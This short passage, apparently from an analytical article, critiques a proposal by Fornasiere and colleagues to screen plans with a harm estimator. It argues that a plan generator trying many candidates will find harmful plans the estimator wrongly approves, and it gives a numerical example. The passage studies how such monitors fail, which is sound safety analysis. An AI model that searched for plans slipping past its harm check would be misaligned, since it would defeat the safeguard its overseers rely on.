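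Fornasiere and colleagues propose using the estimator to predict whether an action is likely to cause harm. But a search for good plans can also find harmful plans that the estimator mistakenly approves, just as model predictive control can exploit errors in a learned model. If the estimator approves one harmful plan in 10,000, a generator that tries a million harmful plans will find about 100 that pass. Developers could limit how many plans the generator tries, but a shorter search would also find fewer good designs.
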